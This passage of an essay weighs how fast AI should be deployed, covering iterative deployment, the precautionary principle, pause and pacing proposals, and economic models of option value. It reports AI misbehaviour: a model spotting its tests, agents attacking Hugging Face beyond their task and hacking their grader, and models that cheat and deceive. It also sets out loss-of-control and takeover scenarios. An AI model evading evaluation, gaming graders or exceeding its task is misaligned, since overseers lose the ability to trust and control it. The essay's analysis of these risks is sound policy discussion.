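By November they had moved a little further. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation called STABL and wrote that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they objected to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They also said they take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI research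 were automated this way. In their tests so far, expert reviewers have rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI follows a policy it calls *iterative deployment*. It releases models in steps, watches how people use them and adjusts before going further. The company traces the idea to GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. It released only a smaller version at first because it worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, argues that people and governments can adjust to powerful AI more easily if it arrives gradually, and that they can work out what they want from it while the stakes are still fairly low.

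The fullest statement of this case is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to come as a sudden jump. Developers could then only practise for it by treating weak models with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each how to make the next one safe, so it wrote that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI said it might test the model in a secure setting or release it only to trusted users. The policy depends on the steps being small, because experience with one model may be little help if the next can do something entirely new.

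OpenAI now described its handling of GPT-2 as too cautious, but Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, thought that the gradual release had been iterative deployment all along, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He also complained that the company's new wording favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025). GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2019.

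OpenAI has since adopted the language of resilience too. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called for an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity, whether AI turned out to be normal technology or something much faster. It also asked for minimal new regulation of models about as capable as those of the time, which would benefit OpenAI because it sells such models.

OpenAI updated its principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) noted that they put less weight on artificial general intelligence than the 2018 version and more on broad rollout. *Our principles* predicts that AI's emergent behaviour will become "increasingly difficult to predict" and proposes deploying in steps and learning from each. When a model is less predictable, its makers can learn more from releasing it, but more can also go wrong at each step. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five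 principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business*, OpenAI promised to err on the side of caution when in doubt and to loosen restrictions only as evidence grows.

During limited use inside OpenAI, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It adds that no fixed set of tests can foresee everything, so developers must be able to pause a model or roll it back. The episode is good evidence for small, reversible steps but much weaker evidence for a release to millions, because few people had access and OpenAI could cut them off at will.

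By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist no longer thought the company's own measures would be enough. In a post calling for "extreme caution", the chief scientist wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling as needed but that broader interventions were required.

### Fast agents, large disasters and unpaid bills

A policy of noticing harm and responding to it fails if the harm is over before anyone notices. Kron, a security commentator quoted by IT Brief New Zealand in July 2026, thinks people cannot practically monitor agents that move at machine speed, so firms will need other agents to do it. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises about a loss of control at a frontier AI company. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the exercises showed monitoring and response lagging well behind what the models could do.

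Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people already manage fast systems. In a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic tools do the high-speed work while people control the system as a whole, and a circuit breaker works without anyone having to react quickly. Their argument is convincing where the operator has fitted a breaker and chosen sensible limits. A criminal won't fit one to his own AI agent, so his victims need automatic defences.

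Some harms may also be too large to absorb, such as an engineered pandemic, which nobody could undo. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that resilience includes making such a disaster less likely, for example by screening DNA orders. They also fear that one company's agent could control almost every consumer device and then fail, so they favour competition and open models. They admit that open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to go carefully and be ready to change course. But releasing open models would be the hardest part of their programme to reverse, because nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.

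Governments have paid for very little of this. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete US federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing. They blame a political system with too many veto points. A president can also restrict a few AI companies more easily than coordinate many agencies, software makers and hospitals. They argue that governments must get better at ordinary policymaking, or they will end up imposing restrictions that are more onerous and less effective.

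Private money may fill some of the gap. The OpenAI Foundation says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it expects to spend heavily on protecting organisations that cannot easily afford AI-ready defences. But a firm may release a model months before a hospital has the budget for new defences. If nobody builds the defences, Narayanan and Kapoor's policy is in practice the same as Thierer's.

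## The case for waiting until the harms are understood

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy depends on people noticing a harm in time to act. The firm's cautious director doubts that they always will. She would withhold the model until someone can explain what it might do. In 2026, many professional AI developers came to share some version of her view.

People who argue for waiting want different things. Some want developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it. Others want to slow all frontier AI development so that safety research can catch up. Others want nobody to build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything) until scientists know how to do it safely. It helps to consider these demands separately, because a good argument for testing one model thoroughly may be a poor argument for an international ban.

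### How much caution?

A drug company has to show regulators that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, and Amodei wants a law that treats frontier AI in much the same way. Under his proposal of November 2026, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model for dangers such as biological misuse and loss of control, and regulators could block a model with unacceptable risks. Altman and Brockman similarly suggest making developers show adequate safeguards at each new threshold. People who put the burden of proof on developers will drop their objection to a model once its developer has good evidence that it is safe, but will ask for the same evidence about the next one.

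In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that researchers testing Astra, an OpenAI model that was extremely good at hacking, found that it could tell it was being tested about half the time. They told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Nobody had shown that Astra would do serious harm, so OpenAI did nothing wrong if critics carry the burden of proof. But if the developer carries it, OpenAI should have waited, even if Astra never hurts anyone.

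But a rule about release offers no protection before a model is released, and the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. *Pacing*, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up, would also cover models that companies are still training or using internally. Amodei and Altman both support it. Amodei would block the training or use of models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. He would presumably lift the block once it had, but he hasn't proposed figures for those levels, so it is hard to know what would satisfy him.

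Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop the building of superintelligence. So do the more than 50,000 people who, according to AI Safety Newsletter, signed a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology. The signatories would lift the prohibition if scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and if the public strongly supported it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty for such a ban. It acknowledges that the treaty would give up America's lead, might leak secrets to inspectors and would cost industry and investors money, but argues that racing is worse.

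Even a complete halt to developing more powerful AI would not affect existing products. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT as they do today.

### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. They agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Both of the firm's directors could accept that, since it only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse for delay and doesn't settle how much precaution is worth taking.

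The Wingspread statement, from the late 1990s, is much stronger. Its signers wanted precautions against threats to health or the environment even where science had not fully established cause and effect. They also wanted the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, to bear the burden of proof. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes both texts and reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objections to them.

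Sunstein calls the principle "hopelessly vague" because it gives no guidance on how much precaution is enough. He also calls it incoherent, which is the most serious objection to its strong form. Under the Wingspread rule, the maker of the model that reads hospital scans must wait until it can prove the model safe. But waiting also threatens patients' health, so whoever proposes to wait should have to prove that waiting is safe. Nobody can prove that, so the rule forbids release, delay and everything in between.

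Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they hate losses more than they enjoy gains, and because many assume that natural things are safer than new ones, even though some natural things, such as tobacco, are harmful. A defender of the strong form could reply that only new activities carry the burden of proof, and that waiting isn't an activity. This reply removes the contradiction, but only by assuming that the present situation is safe, which isn't true for a patient with an undetected tumour.

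Sunstein has still defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic harms whose probability nobody can estimate. He argues that regulators may sensibly guard against the worst outcome in such cases, as long as they also account for the precaution's costs and the new risks it creates. When a harm would be irreversible, he thinks they should pay extra to keep their options open, much as people pay for insurance.

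Whether his own objection also defeats this narrower version depends on which losses count as irreversible. The death of the patient in February, before the March release, is irreversible. If every such loss counts, the narrower principle also forbids both release and delay. To avoid this, it has to compare the size of the losses. It then makes a good case for short delays, because an engineered pandemic could kill a large part of humanity, while holding back one new model for six weeks would do far less harm.

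Sunstein's narrower principle is harder to apply to a ban lasting decades. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, nearly two billion people would die during a thirty-year ban. If superintelligence could have saved most of them, the ban would also be a catastrophe, and a rule about avoiding catastrophes would give no basis for choosing between the ban and extinction. People who care about future generations will still think extinction far worse, since nobody could be born after it, but that is a separate moral premise. The principle therefore supports strict testing of the most dangerous models, and probably pacing, much better than it supports an open-ended ban.

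The principle is also vague about how plausible a catastrophe must be before it counts. Most versions require some minimum of scientific evidence. Ethics Unwrapped questioned in 2025 whether AI met that requirement, because experts disagreed sharply about the danger. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided some evidence about loss of control, but hardly any about extinction.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would not wait and see

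On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject a wait-and-see approach. They think waiting for clearer evidence would be a fatal mistake.

Their argument starts from the point at which AI can do all AI research without people. They see a decent chance that development would then run out of control, possibly in a quiet lab and without any earlier accident to alarm the world. Nobody knows how capable a model has to be for this to happen. They compare human brains with those of chimpanzees to explain why people might not see it coming. Chimpanzee brains are about a quarter of the size but otherwise very similar, and human brains have no extra part for being very clever. Someone looking only at the brains could hardly have told which size would lead to a society that puts people on the moon.

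Thierer's trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can still repair the system. People might not get a second attempt with a system that could outwit its makers, so the first clear proof of danger could come too late to act on. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff in darkness and fog. They allow that people might safely go close to the edge if they understood exactly how intelligence works and how an AI's behaviour changes as it grows more capable, but they think nobody is near that understanding.

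This is a good argument against the rule of carrying on until someone has proved the danger, but it gives no information about how close the danger is. People could have used the same reasoning to stop GPT-2 in 2019, and no model since then has led to catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that this record proves little if nobody knows at what point AI would become catastrophic. But then the case for stopping now, rather than in 2019 or 2030, has to come from other evidence, such as how much of their own research the AI companies have already automated.

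The prediction that there may be no warning has looked somewhat weaker since July 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face alarmed several people running AI companies, well before any model could take over the world. But the effect of a warning depends on how people interpret it. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher, blamed the incident on a "very badly engineered" test environment rather than on runaway AI.

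### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers, who included Bengio and Musk, wanted the labs to spend the time writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would check. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The leading labs carried on, and Musk founded an AI company the same year.

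Amodei still thinks that pausing in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn how to control stronger ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The general objection is that people learn from a pause only if they use it to study, and they need something worth studying. The signers did have a use for the time, which was to write safety rules, and that doesn't require a dangerous model. But six months was an arbitrary length, and no particular condition had to be met before the pause ended.

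*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from later that year, tries to fix this. It starts from the premise that the calls for a moratorium were not tied to tests for dangerous capabilities. Under the scheme, a developer would pause when its model failed such a test, other developers would pause similar work, and they would resume once they had dealt with the problem. This gives researchers a specific fault to investigate and a way to tell when they can stop. In a survey of 51 experts, 93% supported the idea, at least in principle, agreeing that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

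### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They wanted the US government to support international work on the technical methods and rules needed for a deliberate slowdown.

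The lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is why so many people could sign, since they could support preparations without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

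The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of Musk's xAI were largely absent. Willison later gave the total as 1,324, still a small part of the workforce. According to a rough count that Mowshowitz reprints, just under 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed on the first day, though a much larger share of the best-known people had.

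Soares welcomed the statement but thought it far too soft. Experts disagree, he wrote, about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with him about the danger but expected that many fewer people would have signed if the statement had used the word "stop".

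In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously dangerous, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. They work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that generally wants faster innovation. They worry about delaying cures, but they still favour "low-regret" preparations, which would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. This is the easiest part of the cautious case to accept, because someone who thinks each claim has only a one-in-three chance of being true could still reasonably support the preparations.

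### Amodei's essay and the people who refused

Six weeks later Amodei went further and called for a slowdown to begin. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

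Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators in every frontier company, with roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The United States would also try to reach agreements with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. Amodei is not asking companies to halt training or technical progress.

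He also answers the question he put to the signers of 2023. Today's models can act, cheat and deceive, so researchers now have something to study, and he thinks another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has used some of the time to move dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. That work is useful, but the number of repairs is a poor measure of whether anyone understands the next model better.

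Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping models from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

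Trump and Huang both refused. Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. That suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants to tighten controls on the chips China can buy while asking for its cooperation.

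Other critics thought the companies were insincere. The AI researcher Eli David claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to save on training costs because they were losing money and planned to sell shares to the public. McGraw compared the embedded evaluators to cult members who report on their own cult, and wanted companies to disclose their training data and tests instead. But if he is right that OpenAI's test environment was badly built, OpenAI also has a reason to slow down until it can build a better one.

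### Would rivals slow down too?

The Indian Express also reports a simpler objection from the venture capitalist David Sacks. He argued that because Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them.

A company can wait on its own, but the longer it holds back, the more chance its competitors have to release something better and take its customers, investors and best researchers. Rodriguez points out that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed for looser requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. The leading companies could agree to slow down together, but competition law makes that risky, so Amodei wants the government to grant them an exemption.

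An agreement between countries also has to deal with cheating. The New Indian Express compares it to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. From the outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure where the frontier is. Without inspectors inside the data centres, countries would largely have to trust each other to obey a limit on how fast AI improves itself.

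America might not need China's agreement to slow down at first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic slowdown would slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, goes further, claiming that only one country can produce a frontier model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, makes that claim hard to accept without qualification. The more Chinese companies rely on copying, the longer America can slow down alone, but nobody outside those companies knows how much they rely on it.

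### When would the waiting end?

Supporters of early deployment fear that a temporary restraint will become permanent, as do some signers of the July letter. One OpenAI employee promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever" and to resist a bureaucracy of "endless unachievable gates".

The danger that a pause becomes permanent is greatest when the condition for resuming is hard to meet. Scientists may never broadly agree that superintelligence is safe, particularly if nobody is allowed to build the systems that would provide the evidence. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's statement may reply that in that case nobody should build it, which is consistent but amounts to accepting a permanent ban.

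Amodei avoids this problem by setting short periods in advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it to improve later ones. His proposed law would make the wait 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

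Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h who offers to slow down to 85, when the only safe thing is to stop. Häggström supposes that after self-improvement takes off there might be six more generations of models before AI reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei says he needs. Both figures overstate the delay, because people and older models could continue the research during the waits.

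A wait that ends on a fixed date can't become permanent, but it may end before anyone has learned enough. Waiting until the evidence is good enough avoids that problem, but the wait could become permanent. Amodei's extendable period is a compromise, and it works only if the agency can recognise good evidence and is willing to say no. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a similar doubt about Anthropic's promise to stop, because he finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that safe development was impossible. He would also like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, joined it.

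## How the chance to reverse course changes the best pace

People who delay releasing a model are betting that more will be known about it later and that there will still be time to act on that knowledge, while those who release it are often betting that any harm will become apparent soon and that the firm can then withdraw the model. Economists find that the better choice depends mostly on whether the decision can be reversed and whether people learn about harm by waiting or by using the technology.

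### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the main idea in a 1974 paper on developing wild land, and Claude Henry reached the same result independently that year. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or next year. If demand for electricity grows, the dam will earn £100 million more than it costs, and if demand stays flat, it will lose £100 million. There is a 60% chance of growth, and by next year the government will know whether demand has grown. A dam built now is worth £20 million on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the government waits, it can avoid the possible loss by building only if demand has grown. Waiting is therefore worth £60 million on average, minus the cost of the delay, so the government should wait if the delay costs less than £40 million.

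That £40 million is the *option value* of waiting, meaning the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. An irreversible step therefore needs a larger expected benefit than a reversible one to be justified, because it must be worth more than the option it destroys. This is true even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks, since waiting has a better expected outcome.

The extra hurdle disappears if the government could remove the dam next year and get its money back, because it could then build at once and correct any mistake. It also disappears if nobody will know more next year than they do now. So to use this argument for holding back the firm's model, the cautious director has to show that the release would be hard to reverse and that she would learn something by waiting.

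AI also differs from the dam because using a model may reveal harms that nobody would otherwise have found. Building a dam early reveals nothing about future demand, so the government learns just as much if it waits.

### If people learn with time

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT assume that AI is like the dam in this respect. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), they describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster happens, every sector that has adopted the technology does damage, and some of them can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students' education.

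Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain is greater than the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the damage from being stuck. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt first, and more should follow as years pass without a disaster. Adoption should speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

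In this model, a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly, although people who favour early deployment usually treat great promise as a reason to hurry. A more capable technology also does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay at the start gives up relatively little.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an old technology that improves by 2% a year and a new one that improves by 2.6%. They assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and that, if it is, it will arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology at that point could not switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology instead improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption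 should take almost 60 years.

Those figures assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so they aren't a timetable for AI. Under that assumption, the first adopters would take a risk for almost no gain. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, the paper's formula implies that no sector should adopt it for roughly the first 18 years. If it were already much better on the first day, some sectors should start far sooner.

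A more robust reason for regulation in the model is that a private firm gets the gains from a new technology but bears only part of the damage, so it adopts too early. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that was disastrous for democracy. The best remedy in the model is a different tax for each sector, but to set the taxes, a government would need to know the damage in detail. A simpler policy would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen, and let the others use it freely.

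All of this depends on the assumption that people learn at the same speed no matter how little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this mostly for simplicity, and admit that early adoption might help people learn.

### If people learn from use

The economist Joshua Gans changed that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), which distinguishes two ways of finding out about harm. *Lab learning* happens through tests and research, without wide use. *Learning by doing* happens through real use, so people learn more as use grows.

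His model has two periods. In the first, a planner who cares about everyone in society decides how widely people may use a new technology. Under learning by doing, the chance of discovering that a harmful technology is harmful equals the share of possible uses the planner allows, so allowing half of them gives a 50% chance. In the second period, the planner decides again. If adoption is reversible, the planner can end all use of a technology that has turned out to be harmful. If it is irreversible, use can't fall below its first-period level.

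Gans then asks whether the prospect of learning should speed up or slow down first-period adoption. Here, an optimist would adopt the technology on present evidence and a pessimist would not.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

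When people learn by doing and can reverse course, early use provides information without committing anyone to anything later. These conditions are the most favorable for Thierer's trial and error. Irreversibility makes an optimist hold back some uses, because he can add them later if no harm appears. A pessimist may instead allow a little use to find out whether her fears are justified.

If people learn about AI only from lab tests, using it early gives them no extra information. When adoption is reversible, they don't need to wait for the results, so the tests don't affect the first decision. When adoption is irreversible, an optimist has a reason to wait for the results, as Acemoglu and Lensman found, while a pessimist would have waited anyway.

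In the paper, which *Economic Policy* published in 2025, Gans again concludes that learning by doing "generally favours acceleration", and that the case for acceleration is stronger when adoption is potentially reversible. But he doesn't show that people learn about AI's harms mainly through use, which would require evidence from outside the model.

### The two directors in Gans's model

Gans works in symbols, but we can use made-up numbers to illustrate how much reversibility can matter. Suppose a period of full use brings society a benefit *b* of 1 and, if the model is harmful, also does damage *d* of 4. Gains and losses in the second period count 0.9 times as much as they would now. Let *m* be the probability that the model is harmful. The director who wants to release it thinks *m* is 0.20, while his cautious colleague thinks it is 0.35. They agree about everything else, and both want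 what is best for society.

If they expect to learn nothing, full use is worth 1 − 4*m* per period on average. That is positive only if *m* is below 0.25, so he would release the model and she would not.

Now suppose that harm shows only in use and that the firm can withdraw the model after the first period. Full release reveals for certain whether the model is harmful. If it is, the firm withdraws it, and otherwise society gets the benefit again. The two periods together are worth

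(1 − 4*m*) + 0.9(1 − *m*)

which is positive if *m* is below about 0.39. In Gans's symbols, the threshold is (1 + 0.9)*b* / (*d* + 0.9*b*). Both directors would now release the model to everyone. The cautious director expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, but she expects to gain about 0.59 in the second, so the information is worth what she pays for it.

If the firm can't withdraw the model, the optimistic director has to weigh the benefits of early use against the risk of being stuck with a harmful model. For him, the best share of uses to allow at first is

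1/2 + (*b* − *md*) / (2 × 0.9*m*(*d* − *b*))

or about 69%. He would still release the model fully if he thought that *m* was below about 0.15. His colleague wouldn't release it at all, because at 0.35 the danger of being stuck outweighs anything she could learn from a small release. In this example, only a pessimist whose *m* was a little above 0.25 would allow some use in order to learn.

| Share of uses to allow at first | *m* = 0.20 | *m* = 0.35 |
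|---|---|---|
| Nothing to learn | 100% | 0% |
| Learning by doing, reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Learning by doing, irreversible | 69% | 0% |

(Readers who look up Gans's 2024 draft will find a minus sign where the threshold of 0.39 has a plus, which would raise it to 0.61. The draft also has a different formula for partial release, which would give 94% instead of 69%. The figures above follow from the payoffs that Gans defines.)

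The directors still disagree about the danger, but once they are sure they can withdraw the model, they agree about what to do. If they can't, reversibility matters more to her decision than to his.

Learning from lab tests leads to different choices. If the release is reversible, he has no reason to wait for the tests, while she would hold the model back and release it later if sufficiently reliable tests found nothing wrong. If the release is irreversible, he should wait too, provided the tests have more than about a 37% chance of exposing a harmful model. He would gain 0.2 on average by releasing early, but if the tests then exposed a harm, he could not undo a loss that waiting would have avoided.

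### How reliable the switch has to be

Gans considers only the cases where the planner can certainly withdraw a technology and where the planner never can. Real arrangements for withdrawing an AI model fall somewhere in between. A simple calculation from his economic model, which he doesn't do himself, shows how reliable they have to be.

Suppose the firm releases the model to everyone and has a switch that works with probability *r*. The switch here stands for everything the firm needs to get the model out of use. It helps only if the model is harmful, when it saves a net loss of *d* − *b* in the second period. It is therefore worth

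*r* × 0.9*m*(*d* − *b*)

on average. At the cautious director's *m* of 0.35, a perfect switch is worth about 0.95. A full release without any switch would cost 0.76 on average, so the switch must work at least 80% of the time before she should agree to the release. For her colleague, who thinks that *m* is 0.20, a switch that works about 32% of the time is enough to make full release better than partial release.

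The firm also has to notice the harm before it can use the switch. Gans assumes that full use always reveals the harm. If it might not, the cautious director has to multiply the chance of noticing by the chance that the switch works, and she still needs a result of at least 80%. A 90% chance of each gives 81%, which is barely enough, but an 85% chance of each gives about 72%, which is too low.

The 80% is how often the switch works when the model is harmful. The firm could withdraw a well-behaved model in a hundred drills and still not know how often the switch would work on a harmful one. A model that had spread copies of itself, for example, would be much harder to withdraw.

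The firm could also reduce the damage itself. If society's defences cut *d* from 4 to 2, the cautious director would allow about 98% of uses even without a switch, and a perfect switch would be worth only a third as much to her as before. Gans argues more generally that, when adoption is reversible and people learn by doing, reducing the damage leaves less to gain from learning about it early. So Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience can partly substitute for a switch, and it also leaves less reason to rush a release just to find out what goes wrong.

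### Harm that comes before anyone can react

In Gans's model, "reversible" means that the planner can withdraw the technology but cannot undo the harm it has already done. Even a perfect off-switch prevents only the damage that would have come after the first period.

This reasoning is reasonable for a model that gives thousands of people bad advice every day, because withdrawing it prevents most of the harm it would have done over the years. But it isn't reasonable for a model that helps someone release an engineered virus, because the virus keeps spreading after the firm withdraws the model. Even a reliable off-switch can't prevent a harm that is already irreversible when people first see it.

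Gans also assumes that damage grows in proportion to use, so a release to 1% of customers does only 1% of the damage. This can understate the risk of small releases, because a single customer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Gans wrote mainly about job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and he notes that people associate catastrophe more with artificial general intelligence than with the AI of 2024. His argument for speed applies to harms that build up gradually, and it doesn't justify dismissing worries about sudden and permanent ones.

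### Pilots

Businesses often choose something between full deployment and waiting, such as a pilot. In a pilot, a company spends a limited amount to learn how to use the technology and then decides whether to commit. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), Gaurav Tewari, an investor at Omega Venture Partners, models a company choosing among these three options for AI. Tewari finds that a pilot beats waiting exactly when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

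Greater uncertainty about how good future AI will be makes pilots and waiting more attractive, but not immediate deployment, because a company that pilots or waits can expand its use of AI if the technology turns out well and hold back if it doesn't. Faster progress can also favour delay if a system installed today would get only a small part of next year's improvements. A hospital that expects much better scan-reading models soon might therefore try one in a single department before rebuilding its computer systems around it.

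Tewari counts only the company's own gains and losses. He assumes the company can abandon a pilot and lose only what it has spent, but an agent in a pilot can still harm outsiders. His model is a good argument for small, staged commitments by customers, but it isn't evidence that small releases are safe for everyone else.

### Speed limits

People probably learn about AI both by waiting and by using it. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo of MIT put both kinds of learning into one model. A firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, either by developing it further or by deploying it more widely, and can never scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too willing to take risks because it gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or loses less if it turns out badly.

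They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap based on the evidence available at the time. For the firm with the invoice agent, the regulator might allow a thousand customers in the first month and ten thousand in the third if nothing worrying had appeared. Below the cap, the firm would pay no special tax and could scale up as slowly as it liked.

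This works because the firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator, so the regulator can trust the firm's caution more than its enthusiasm. If the firm chooses to stay below the cap, the regulator has no reason to push it to go faster. If the firm wants to exceed the cap, it may have learned that the technology is safe, or it may just be ignoring harm to others. The regulator can't tell which, so it leaves the cap unchanged until it has its own evidence.

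Staying below the cap also has option value. A firm that scales up less this month has less to regret if bad news arrives next month, but it gives up some benefit if the news is good. This is the same tradeoff as in the dam example, except that the firm also learns something from partial deployment.

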